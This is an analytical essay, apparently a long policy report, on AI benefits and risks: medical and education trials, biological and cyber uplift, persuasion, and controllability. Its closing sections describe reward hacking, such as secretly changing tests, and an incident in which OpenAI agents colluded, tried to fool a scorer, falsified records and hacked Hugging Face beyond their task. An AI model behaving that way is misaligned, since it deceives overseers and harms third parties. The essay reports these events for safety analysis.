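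Companies might also spend the time on products or on better ways to train the next model. If each step depended on progress in monitoring, as Pachocki suggests, they would have a reason to do the safety work. Someone outside the companies would still have to decide whether they had made enough progress.

### The cost of delayed benefits

Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later. If a slowdown delays medical research, some people will die of diseases that would otherwise have been cured in time, and nobody will be able to identify them.

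How much harm a slowdown does depends on its form. If Anthropic's models are improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate, a limit that halved that rate would return them to roughly the pace of 2024 and early 2025, which few people considered slow at the time. Doctors could keep using existing models, and developers could exempt specialised medical tools. A ban lasting decades would do far more harm, because it could deny a generation cures that only more capable AI would find. Justifying that ban would take much stronger evidence of danger than justifying a year of slower progress.

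Supporters of restraint may still reject a particular plan. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that people should try hard to gain the ability to slow AI when safety requires it, and that even brief or partial success could make a significant difference. But it also warns that, as people learn more, the restrictions governments can actually impose may turn out to do more harm than good.

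## Whether more knowledgeable AI improves results for its users

Exams can show what a model knows, but to find out whether that knowledge helps people, researchers have to give them the model and see how well they do. The best way is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the AI. Trials in medicine and education have found that users often gain much less than the model's exam scores would suggest, and sometimes do worse than people without the model.

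### Patients who consult a chatbot

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 UK adults to act out medical scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some could consult one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The rest used whatever they would normally use at home, usually a web search or their own knowledge.

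When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. They chose actions about as well as the group without a model, but that group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

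Much of the models' knowledge never came up in the conversations. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, often because people left out important symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the person added more later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

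The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, and people had to pick out the good ones. Only 34% of the suggestions were relevant, compared with 39% of the conditions people finally listed, so people did little better than picking from the suggestions at random.

The models' scores on medical exam questions poorly predicted how well people did with them. Llama 3 did best on its own and Command R+ did worst, but Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition most often when talking to people. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with simulated patients, an inexpensive way to test a chatbot. The simulated patients got better results than real people did, and only weakly predicted real people's results.

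The participants were acting, and someone who is really ill might describe the symptoms more carefully. The models are also old now. According to ICT&health's *How well does OpenAI's GPT-5 answer health questions?*, the rate of false statements on medical questions fell from 15.8% with GPT-4o to 1.6% with GPT-5 when given extra time to think. Greater accuracy should make the dark-room mistake rarer, but it won't help someone who forgets to mention the most important symptom unless the model also gets better at asking about symptoms.

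### Clinicians who get AI advice

Bean and colleagues cite one study in which AI didn't help radiologists read chest X-rays, and another in which it helped doctors only slightly with diagnosis. In both, the AI did better alone than the doctors did with its help, even though trained clinicians might be expected to use a model better than untrained users, because they know which symptoms matter and can recognise a good suggestion.

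The largest trials of a language model in everyday care took place in Kenya. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, employs clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often treat patients without a doctor. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to read an officer's notes during a visit and warn of possible mistakes. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked for Penda or OpenAI, studied nearly 40,000 visits in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support*. Officers with the tool made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment than officers without it.

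In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested whether patients did better too. They randomly assigned 52 officers to use the tool and 51 to work without it, and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the tool may have made no difference.

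The raw and adjusted results can point in opposite directions because the share of patients seen by officers with AI varied between clinics. At one clinic, officers with AI saw 1,088 of the trial's patients and officers without it saw 401. At another, the numbers were 90 and 585. If patients at some clinics were sicker, the raw rates would be misleading. At 14 of the 16 clinics, the estimate favoured the tool.

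Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool led to five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one could still be worth having because the AI cost four cents per patient. Patients in the AI group also spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics.

The tool clearly improved the officers' notes. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to find the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had AI. But 98% of patients whose officers didn't have AI had no treatment failure, so the tool had little room to improve outcomes. Penda's clinics also had regular audits, and AI might help more in clinics with lower standards.

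Officers often did not fully follow good advice. The experts examined 1,000 cases in which the tool had issued its most serious kind of warning and rated its advice as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92% of them. Officers followed the advice completely in only 20% of cases and partly in 57%. The experts thought the officers' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified in 72% of cases.

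Two weeks may also be too short to detect some benefits. Michigan Public (2026) describes a visit in which Njeri, one of Penda's officers, heard a whoosh in a baby's chest. She says that she would normally have sent the child home, but that the tool prompted her to refer him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Early treatment could help that child a great deal without changing the trial's results.

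Such trials are always somewhat out of date. This one ended in July 2025, and developers had released much stronger models by the time the journal accepted the paper in June 2026. No one yet knows whether officers would follow a stronger model's advice more often.

### AI in breast screening

AI has a better record in breast screening, where nobody has to describe symptoms to it. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In a trial there, according to Lund University, an AI system marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it.

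*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) compares the number of interval cancers with and without AI. These are cancers that screening misses and doctors find before the next screening is due or within two years of the last one. Among 105,934 women, there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without it, according to HealthDay (2026). That is a 12% reduction, but only about 82 cases against 93, a difference that chance could easily produce. The trial was designed to test whether screening with AI was no worse than ordinary screening, and the results met that standard. ecancer reports that screening with AI also found more clinically relevant cancers without more false alarms. It also reduces the workload of radiologists, who are in short supply.

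This is strong evidence that AI can help patients, but the system is a narrow tool, like AlphaFold, so the evidence does little to support the case for broad capability growth.

### Students who use a chatbot or a tutor

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) tested whether the way people use a model matters. Nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey took part during their mathematics classes. One group practised with a plain GPT-4 chatbot, and another used a GPT-4 tutor instructed to give hints instead of answers, in order to protect learning. A third group had no AI.

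An early version of *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* reports that a plain chatbot raised students' practice scores by 48% and an AI tutor raised them by 127%. The students then took an exam without AI. Those who had practised with the chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, while those who had used the tutor scored about the same as the group without AI.

The chatbot and the tutor were based on the same model, so the harm came from how students used it. *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) describes the chatbot as a crutch. A more knowledgeable chatbot could make this worse, since students have even less reason to work through a problem if the chatbot's answer is always right. The guarded tutor avoided the harm, but students' large gains during practice didn't lead to better exam results.

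An exam without AI can still test a skill these students need, even if they will always have AI, because someone who can't do the mathematics will find it hard to notice when an AI has made a mistake. Some other skills may no longer be needed, just as few people now need to do long division by hand. In an interview with FutureEd about *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a working paper from June 2026, the researcher Rismanchian worried that students were giving up on thinking for themselves in writing and science too. Agweyu and colleagues raise a similar concern about clinicians, who could lose skills if they relied on AI for years.

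### Scientific results of 2026

AI's most impressive results in 2026 were in mathematics. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

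The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several independent programs had checked the reasoning. Mathematicians could therefore trust the proof even though none of them had read it.

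According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search, starting with an easier version of the problem and then moving to one in which he hoped to combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

The proof establishes the many results that assumed the hypothesis. But mathematicians had long believed the hypothesis was true, and they most wanted a proof to give them new ideas they could use elsewhere, which they don't have yet. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop", ran to more than 250,000 pages.

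In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's view that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Medicine is much harder to test. Agweyu and colleagues needed three months and thousands of patients to evaluate one tool, and still couldn't rule out a small benefit.

Outside mathematics, experts also have to judge which results matter. In *Claude-shaped science* (2026), the physicist Matthew Schwartz describes tools for exact calculations that he built with Claude. Because similar calculations turn up in many sciences, Claude found uses for the tools in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. This supports the case for broad knowledge, since a model trained only on physics could hardly have made these connections. But many of the connections were correct but uninteresting, and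 Schwartz needed experts in each field to steer the work towards questions that mattered.

AI can also check other people's research. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) used a language model to rerun the calculations behind 4,452 published economics articles. The model flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the articles or their appendices. It also made a calculation in 496 articles more than ten times as fast without losing accuracy. A team of people could not easily have checked so many papers, but people still have to determine which discrepancies affect an article's conclusions.

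### Knowing when not to answer

A model that knows more facts may still be bad at recognising which facts it doesn't know. Researchers can measure this with factual questions that a model may decline to answer. The model's *guessing rate* is then:

wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions declined)

In other words, it is how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the right answer.

Suppose one model answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 60% of the rest, giving 12 wrong answers. A second model answers only 60 correctly but guesses wrongly on 5% of the rest, giving two wrong answers. The first model gives 20 more right answers and 10 more wrong ones. If users can't tell which answers are guesses, the first model is better for them only when a wrong answer does less than twice as much harm as a right answer does good. That is probably the case for a pub quiz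 but not for questions about drug doses.

The way developers score models can encourage guessing. If a test gives a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a refusal, guessing never lowers the score. If each wrong answer costs c points, a model should answer only when its chance of being right, p, satisfies:

p > c / (1 + c)

If the penalty for a wrong answer is one point, a model should answer when it is more than 50% sure; if the penalty is nine points, it should be more than 90% sure. Developers can therefore make a model more cautious without teaching it new facts, provided that it can judge how likely it is to be right. A model that declined every question would have a guessing rate of zero, so a low rate is useful only if the model also knows a lot.

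Good's theorem assumes that people know how far to trust their information. A model that indicates when it lacks information brings its users closer to this, which may help them more than a few extra facts would.

### When added knowledge reaches the user

Bean and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how much a more knowledgeable model would have helped their participants. The models could identify a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, and their responses included one in about 69% of conversations, but at most 34.5% of participants' answers did. If the models could have identified a relevant condition in every case, and the same proportion of those conditions had reached participants' answers, participants would have succeeded in about 36% of cases. If participants had instead accepted every relevant suggestion the models made, they would have succeeded in about 69%.

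Extra knowledge matters much more when existing models lack the knowledge to answer a question. Someone with a rare disease gains little from a well-designed chatbot with no information about the disease, and an older model would have helped Alpöge little. He also had the expertise to guide Claude and a reliable way to check the result. People who have both can benefit from a stronger model almost immediately.

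Better models could also convey more of their knowledge in conversation. A model might ask about a missing symptom or read the patient's records itself. These are general abilities rather than medical facts, which supports the case for broad capability growth. Developers can also depend less on people by letting AI make some decisions itself, as the Swedish screening system did when it determined how many radiologists would read a mammogram. But if nobody reviews those decisions, a confident mistake is more likely to reach the patient, so the system's ability to recognise when it is unsure becomes more important.

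OpenAI, which worked with Penda on its tool, calls the difference between what models can do and how people use them the "model-implementation gap". For most patients and students, closing that gap would probably do more good over the next few years than adding to what models know. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on spreading the use of existing AI. In frontier research, the evidence fits Amodei's view better, because new capabilities have already given experts results they couldn't get otherwise. Users' expertise may also matter for misuse, since a novice asking about dual-use biology could get stuck in the same ways as Bean and colleagues' participants.

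## How much AI knowledge helps people who intend harm

The evidence that AI adds danger is strongest for cyberattacks, which it has clearly helped people carry out. The evidence on biological weapons is mixed. In the largest laboratory trial so far, beginners with AI were no more likely to finish the core work than beginners with only the internet, although the models they used are now out of date. AI has been more persuasive than human experts in open conversation but had little effect when it argued covertly.

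### What volunteers can tell us about attackers

Researchers usually measure uplift by giving some volunteers an AI model and others only the internet, then comparing how many succeed at a task. They can't ask people to make a weapon, so they choose safe tasks that call for similar skills.

The same result can sound large or small depending on how researchers report it. Suppose 5% of people succeed without AI and 17% succeed with it. The gain is 12 percentage points, and success is 3.4 times as likely. The *odds* of success, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are 3.9 times as high. If the figures were 50% and 62%, the gain would still be 12 points, but success would be only 1.24 times as likely. The gain in percentage points matters most for estimating harm, because it shows how many more out of every 100 people who try will succeed.

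Studies with volunteers could overestimate or underestimate how much AI helps real attackers. A determined attacker might work for years, much longer than a study lasts, or recruit someone with training. But attackers also have to obtain materials and avoid attention, which studies usually leave out. Average results can also obscure large effects on the few people who matter most. If AI made one beginner in a hundred dangerous and did nothing for the rest, a trial with 150 people would probably not detect the effect.

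These studies also measure only how likely people are to succeed once researchers have told them to try. AI might also persuade more people that an attack is feasible, which Bostrom would call an attention hazard. If it doubled both the number of people who try and their chance of success, there would be four times as many successful attacks, but a volunteer study would detect only the doubled chance of success.

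### Beginners in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could guide beginners through real laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience took part in up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They were randomly assigned to two groups: 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while 76 could use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

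The five tasks used a harmless virus to model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had a well-equipped laboratory and could try as often as they liked, but they were given no instructions and had to work out which materials to ask for.

The three tasks at the core of the process were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five people without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the comparison is very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval ranges from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI more than doubling it.

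AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times.

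The researchers had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of people without AI and 40.4% of people with it would complete the core tasks. Because far fewer did, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Active Site, which ran the trial, says in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". That is a fair reading, but a moderate effect remains quite possible.

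Even so, the result surprised most of the specialists and forecasters who had tried to predict it, according to METR (2026), one of whose researchers helped run the trial. Shortly before the trial began, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Several people lowered their estimates of the current risk after seeing how little AI had helped beginners in the trial.

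METR warns that the trial may still underestimate what AI could do for an attacker. For example, 40% of the people with AI never showed it a photo of their work, though a photo might have helped it spot a problem. But heavier use of AI didn't predict success at growing cells. Both groups said YouTube was the most helpful resource, probably because physical techniques are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

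### Beginners at a computer

AI helped beginners much more when they did all the work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners eight sets of difficult biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy was about 5% for people with only the internet and over 17% for people with AI, or roughly three and a half times as high. The paper describes people with AI as 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds.

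On a virology troubleshooting test, beginners scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it. Experts without AI scored 22.2%, but they had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The sample was also small. Ten people without a science background did the written and multiple-choice questions, and 47 with technical backgrounds did the longer programming tasks.

On most of the tests, AI scored higher alone than beginners did with its help. In molecular biology, for example, it scored 49.2% alone, while beginners using it scored 25.3%. Bean and colleagues found the same pattern among people seeking medical advice. This pattern is less reassuring when people intend harm, because an attacker could learn to interfere less and copy the AI's answer.

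AI gave no advantage on one long virology problem, on which people scored 53.4% with it and 58.2% without it. Everyone had received the most important scientific paper for the problem, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the need to search for information. The result is weak evidence because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help. But it fits the idea that much of AI's help came from finding and explaining published research.

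### Wrong advice from the older models

The beginners in the laboratory might have failed because they lacked practical skill or because the AI gave them bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* Researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND, a research institute, reviewed the participants' conversations with AI and their laboratory notebooks.

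They concentrated on assembling DNA. Before touching any equipment, participants had to choose the right pieces from a supplied collection and the right method of joining them. These choices required no manual skill, so AI should have been especially useful.

Sixty people in the AI group requested materials, but only 29 had a workable plan. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces in their last attempt, and four more used the wrong method. Twelve of the remaining 29 (41%) assembled the DNA successfully. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 as having chosen correctly, which made most of the failures seem to have happened during the lab work, but many people had requested several pieces, including wrong ones.

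These figures give a rough estimate of how much better advice would have helped. If all 60 people had started with a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have assembled the DNA. Of the 12 who actually assembled it, four completed all the core tasks. At that rate, about eight of the 25 would have done so, or 11% of the AI group, compared with the actual 5.2%. Correcting this one kind of mistake might have doubled the group's success rate, but almost nine in ten people would still not have finished. The true gain could be smaller, because the people who found the right plan may also have been better at laboratory work.

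Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better, and they think a new trial could find more uplift. The trial would need to test people as well as models, because a beginner can still misunderstand a correct plan or carry it out badly.

The three studies suggest that gaps in models' knowledge limited what beginners could do in 2025, and that newer models have probably eased this limit. Unlike the patients in Bean and colleagues' experiment, whose models usually had the right answer, the beginners in the laboratory often consulted models that didn't, and they lacked the training to notice. As models make fewer mistakes, beginners need less expertise to use them safely or dangerously. The remaining protection then depends on how hard the practical work is.

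### How hard it is to learn laboratory skills

*Tacit knowledge* is know-how that people gain through practice and find difficult to write down. Many security specialists see it as the main obstacle to a beginner who wants to make a biological weapon. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by SecureBio scientists (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), disputes this. It distinguishes routine skills, such as measuring small amounts of liquid, from an expert's judgement about why an experiment has failed in a way nobody has documented. It estimates that a person can learn basic manual techniques in weeks without a teacher, whereas expert judgement takes years.

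Jia and colleagues argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only routine skills. They point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022, and that 7,500 students a year enter an international competition to engineer biological systems.

Both sides can cite the laboratory trial. More than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells, a task that experts had expected to depend heavily on tacit knowledge. But 94% of all participants failed to complete the core tasks in eight weeks, even though the researchers had supplied the laboratory and simplified some of the work. University students also have teachers to correct them, so the number of graduates is weak evidence of how well people learn alone.

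If Jia and colleagues are right, millions of people already have the basic skills, but few want to use them for mass murder. Helping beginners could still add a great deal of danger. Suppose two million of a country's 200 million adults have the skills, and one adult in a million would use them this way, which makes two potential attackers. If AI gave the same ability to every adult, there would be about 200.

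Automation might also let people avoid much of the practical work. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn plain-language requests into DNA experiments. People still had to build and stock it, and step in when some equipment failed. The published experiments didn't involve living cells or measure how much the system would help a beginner.

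*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, tested whether AI agents could use specialised software for biological design. Many of the seven models scored about 80% when asked which program did a particular job, but all did worse when they had to choose one for a realistic project. The models could run the two programs the researchers tried, but not reliably. Giving them more biological detail didn't consistently improve the results, so an expert who could supply that detail wouldn't always have had much advantage over a beginner.

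### Scientists with their own laboratories

Beginners have the most to learn from AI, but trained scientists are much closer to being able to do serious harm. METR notes that the laboratory trial tested only beginners. Studying whether AI helps expert teams design something new would be much harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and success is difficult to define.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes five cases of researchers using Claude for work that could support biological weapons. Some worked on state-backed projects, and they reached Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. One researcher spent weeks planning bird flu experiments. Filters kept this person on weaker models, and Anthropic thinks the help these models gave was mostly clerical. In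 about an hour, another user had the much stronger Opus 5 draft a complete grant application for poxvirus research.

Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these scientists intended harm. Much of their work could also lead to vaccines or painkillers, and a scientist may not know what a government plans to do with the results. Most people in the Soviet biological weapons programme believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Anthropic concludes that the cases are not evidence of an imminent biological threat from people using Claude. The cases do show that trained scientists want Claude's help enough to get round restrictions, but not how much faster that help makes their work.

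Even so, 70% of more than 100 national security experts surveyed said that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two or three years, according to *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026). They were most concerned that it would help less skilled people and states. But the experts who forecast the laboratory trial were also well informed, and they overestimated how much AI would help beginners.

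### Cyberattacks

An AI agent can write and run a cyberattack itself, so the attacker needs no manual skill and doesn't have to follow advice correctly. The agent can also test an attack on a copy of the target and keep changing it until it works. Yudkowsky expects AI to become very good at anything people can test conclusively, and breaking into computers fits that description well.

OpenAI's agents have hacked into Hugging Face, and models that anyone can download are also improving fast. The Next Web (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the Chinese company's model scored 81% on a hacking test, compared with 33% for its predecessor, even though Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from its training data.

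Criminals, spies and activists have already used AI in attacks. None of the attacks Anthropic describes involved its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. In spring 2026, a single French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks, using AI access stolen from other customers. The activist took about 140,000 records, including information about people's political opinions, from a platform for managing political campaigns.

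Other cases involved small groups. Criminals with suspected links to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used AI agents to do nearly all the work of breaking into a software company and taking data belonging to about 200 of its customers. A Chinese group that included two undergraduates targeted about fifty organisations and ran agents around the clock to search for unknown security flaws. One part of this effort found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. A Russian espionage group used AI at every stage of its operations and stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government body.

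Anthropic says that campaigns like these would have required many skilled operators even a year earlier. This is its investigators' judgement, since nobody can rerun the attacks without AI. The company also chose its most notable cases, so they don't show how common such attacks are. But the attackers did steal data, and AI did much of the work, whereas Anthropic's biology cases involve research that somebody might later misuse. The evidence of added danger is therefore strongest for cyberattacks, even though a biological attack could kill far more people.

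### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Narayanan and Kapoor expect defenders to benefit more than attackers because they can use the same AI tools to find their own flaws first. The Russian case shows that AI can also take an advantage away from defenders. Spies used to have to spend time rebuilding their tools once defenders had taught security software to recognise them. The Russian group's agents checked whether security software had recognised the group's tools and automatically rewrote any that had been detected. Anthropic says this shifts the burden back to defenders because a capable attacker can, at least in theory, adapt faster than they can respond.

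The same knowledge can help attackers and defenders unequally, even if both have it. Suppose attackers need 30 days to exploit a newly published software flaw and a hospital needs 20 days to install the fix, so the hospital is safe. Now suppose AI makes both sides' technical work ten times as fast, so the attackers need only three days. If 10 of the hospital's 20 days were spent getting approvals and waiting for a quiet time to restart its machines, AI doesn't shorten those days. The hospital still needs 11 days and is vulnerable for eight of them.

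A software company that tests a product before release can remove a flaw before attackers see it, and a single correction protects every customer. So AI probably favours defenders of new, well-maintained software and attackers of old systems that nobody has time to update. Finding software flaws also does little to stop attackers who use stolen passwords and access keys, which is how most of the ShinyHunters intrusions began. Defenders can use AI to look for exposed keys too, but they have to replace those keys before an attacker finds them.

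Anthropic's cases can't settle which side is gaining more overall, because they leave out the attacks that AI helped to prevent.

### Persuasion and fraud

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) compared AI with people who persuade others for a living or in competitions. The AI beat debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This is a harder test than the one in most uplift studies, because it compared AI with trained people rather than with a web search.

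*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against participants' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, whereas a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

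The difference suggests that a propagandist's main problem is getting people to listen. An open conversation can be entirely about the policy, but someone who asks a chatbot for recipes gives it few chances to bring up economics. An outsider with access to a strong model would still have to find an audience, while the company that runs a popular chatbot, or a government that controls the company, already has one. Among 100 million users, a shift of 1 percentage point would be like a million people changing their minds, which could decide a close election.

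Fraudsters can use AI to deceive people who want someone to talk to. Anthropic describes a Chinese company that used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play many of their supposed members. During two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 invented characters talked to at least 25,000 people. The company advertised the service as fully human and hired people for video calls and other tasks that the AI couldn't do.

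Claude sent about 2.36 million messages in those two weeks. At one minute per message, the company would have needed about 490 people working 40 hours a week to write them. Claude helped the fraud by replacing this labour cheaply, and the chatbots only had to be good enough to keep lonely people talking. A more knowledgeable model would probably add little to such a fraud, although a cheaper one could make it much bigger.

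## Whether more capable systems are harder to control

More capable AI systems don't always misbehave more often. In one test, Anthropic's newest model overstepped its limits far less often than a model the company released earlier in 2026. But a more capable system can do more damage when it misbehaves. Good test results have also become harder to trust, because the newest models so often infer that they may be in a test.

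### Knowledge, independence and unintended goals

A system's knowledge, independence and goals can each change without the others, though people often treat them as one thing. A medical model can have far more knowledge than its predecessor and still only answer questions. A simple share-trading program with almost no knowledge can run for weeks without supervision. The agent that went to the coin's old location had an unintended goal, although it had very little knowledge and could harm nobody.

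A system that knows more has more plans to choose from, including harmful ones. If it works independently, it has time to carry out a plan before anyone notices. It may choose a plan that its developers would reject if it has a goal they did not intend.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, point out that a system with unintended goals can still be under control if its safeguards are strong enough. People disagree about whether safeguards can be strong enough for a very capable system.

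### Better search for a flawed target

Developers can reward only what they can measure. They may want software that works, for example, but reward software that passes automated tests. *Reward hacking* happens when a system exploits the difference, and a more capable system may be better at finding ways to do so.

Suppose an AI system generates several plans for a program and always chooses the one with the highest test score. One plan in 1,000 is a loophole, such as secretly changing the tests, which gets a perfect score but does the customer 100 units of harm.

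| Plans considered | Chance of finding a loophole | Value of the best honest plan | Average value to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 80 | 78 |
| 100 | 10% | 90 | 72 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 95 | −28 |

The test scores improve from row to row while the customer does worse. This can happen even if the system has no intent to harm anyone.

If the developers close 99 of every 100 loopholes, the system that considers 1,000 plans will find a loophole only about 1% of the time, and the average value rises to 93. More capability is useful again. But a later system that considers 100,000 plans would again have a 63% chance of finding a loophole, so the developers have to keep improving the test.

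The example leaves out one way capability could make a system safer. A system that understands what the developers meant could recognise a loophole and reject it. Whether it does depends on its training as well as its understanding.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents knew they were going beyond what the company had asked of them, but carried on. Two members of METR's staff and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated how this led to the attack on Hugging Face (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

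OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one particular flaw. This was impossible for an estimated 30–40% of the programs, though the agents weren't told so at the start. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but some found they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way in less than a week.

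Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the code that proved success without breaking into anything. But they expected an automatic scorer to read the records of their work and reject a code obtained this way, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments to the others. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own task, because the results might help the rest. Others learned to falsify their records. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, although all the ones the investigators noticed were small trials.

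The agents attacked Hugging Face to look for records that would show how the scorer worked. They found a working login exposed on the internet, and about 700 agents joined the attack. They eventually ran their own code on the company's servers. Many acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined to help the other agents.

The attack died down on 12 July, after many of the agents' runs had ended and the search had found little useful. The investigation did not cover how far the agents had compromised Hugging Face's systems. Amodei writes that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal.

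The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days, and the company could remove non-public information from their report. They had far too many records to read, so they used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. About 5% of the attacking agents ran on the same model, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Most of the others ran on an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The incident is therefore weak evidence about how often released models behave like this, but it does show that a released model could take part in such an attack.

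### Readings of the incident

Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a group of more capable agents with the same faults could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He gives no calculation for this. He also says that OpenAI is not the only company with this problem, and that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry.

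LeCun was right to blame the sandboxes, since the agents should never have been able to reach each other or the internet. But OpenAI had instructed each agent to use only the specified flaw, so he was wrong that they did what people had asked. The agents may have treated messages from one another as new instructions. One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to work together in some situations, which might explain why they helped each other so readily.

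The attack depended on the agents' knowledge, their independence and an unintended goal. If they had known less about computer security, they could not have broken in, and if they had run for only ten minutes, they would not have had time to organise. If they had cared about doing the task honestly, they would have reported that it was impossible.

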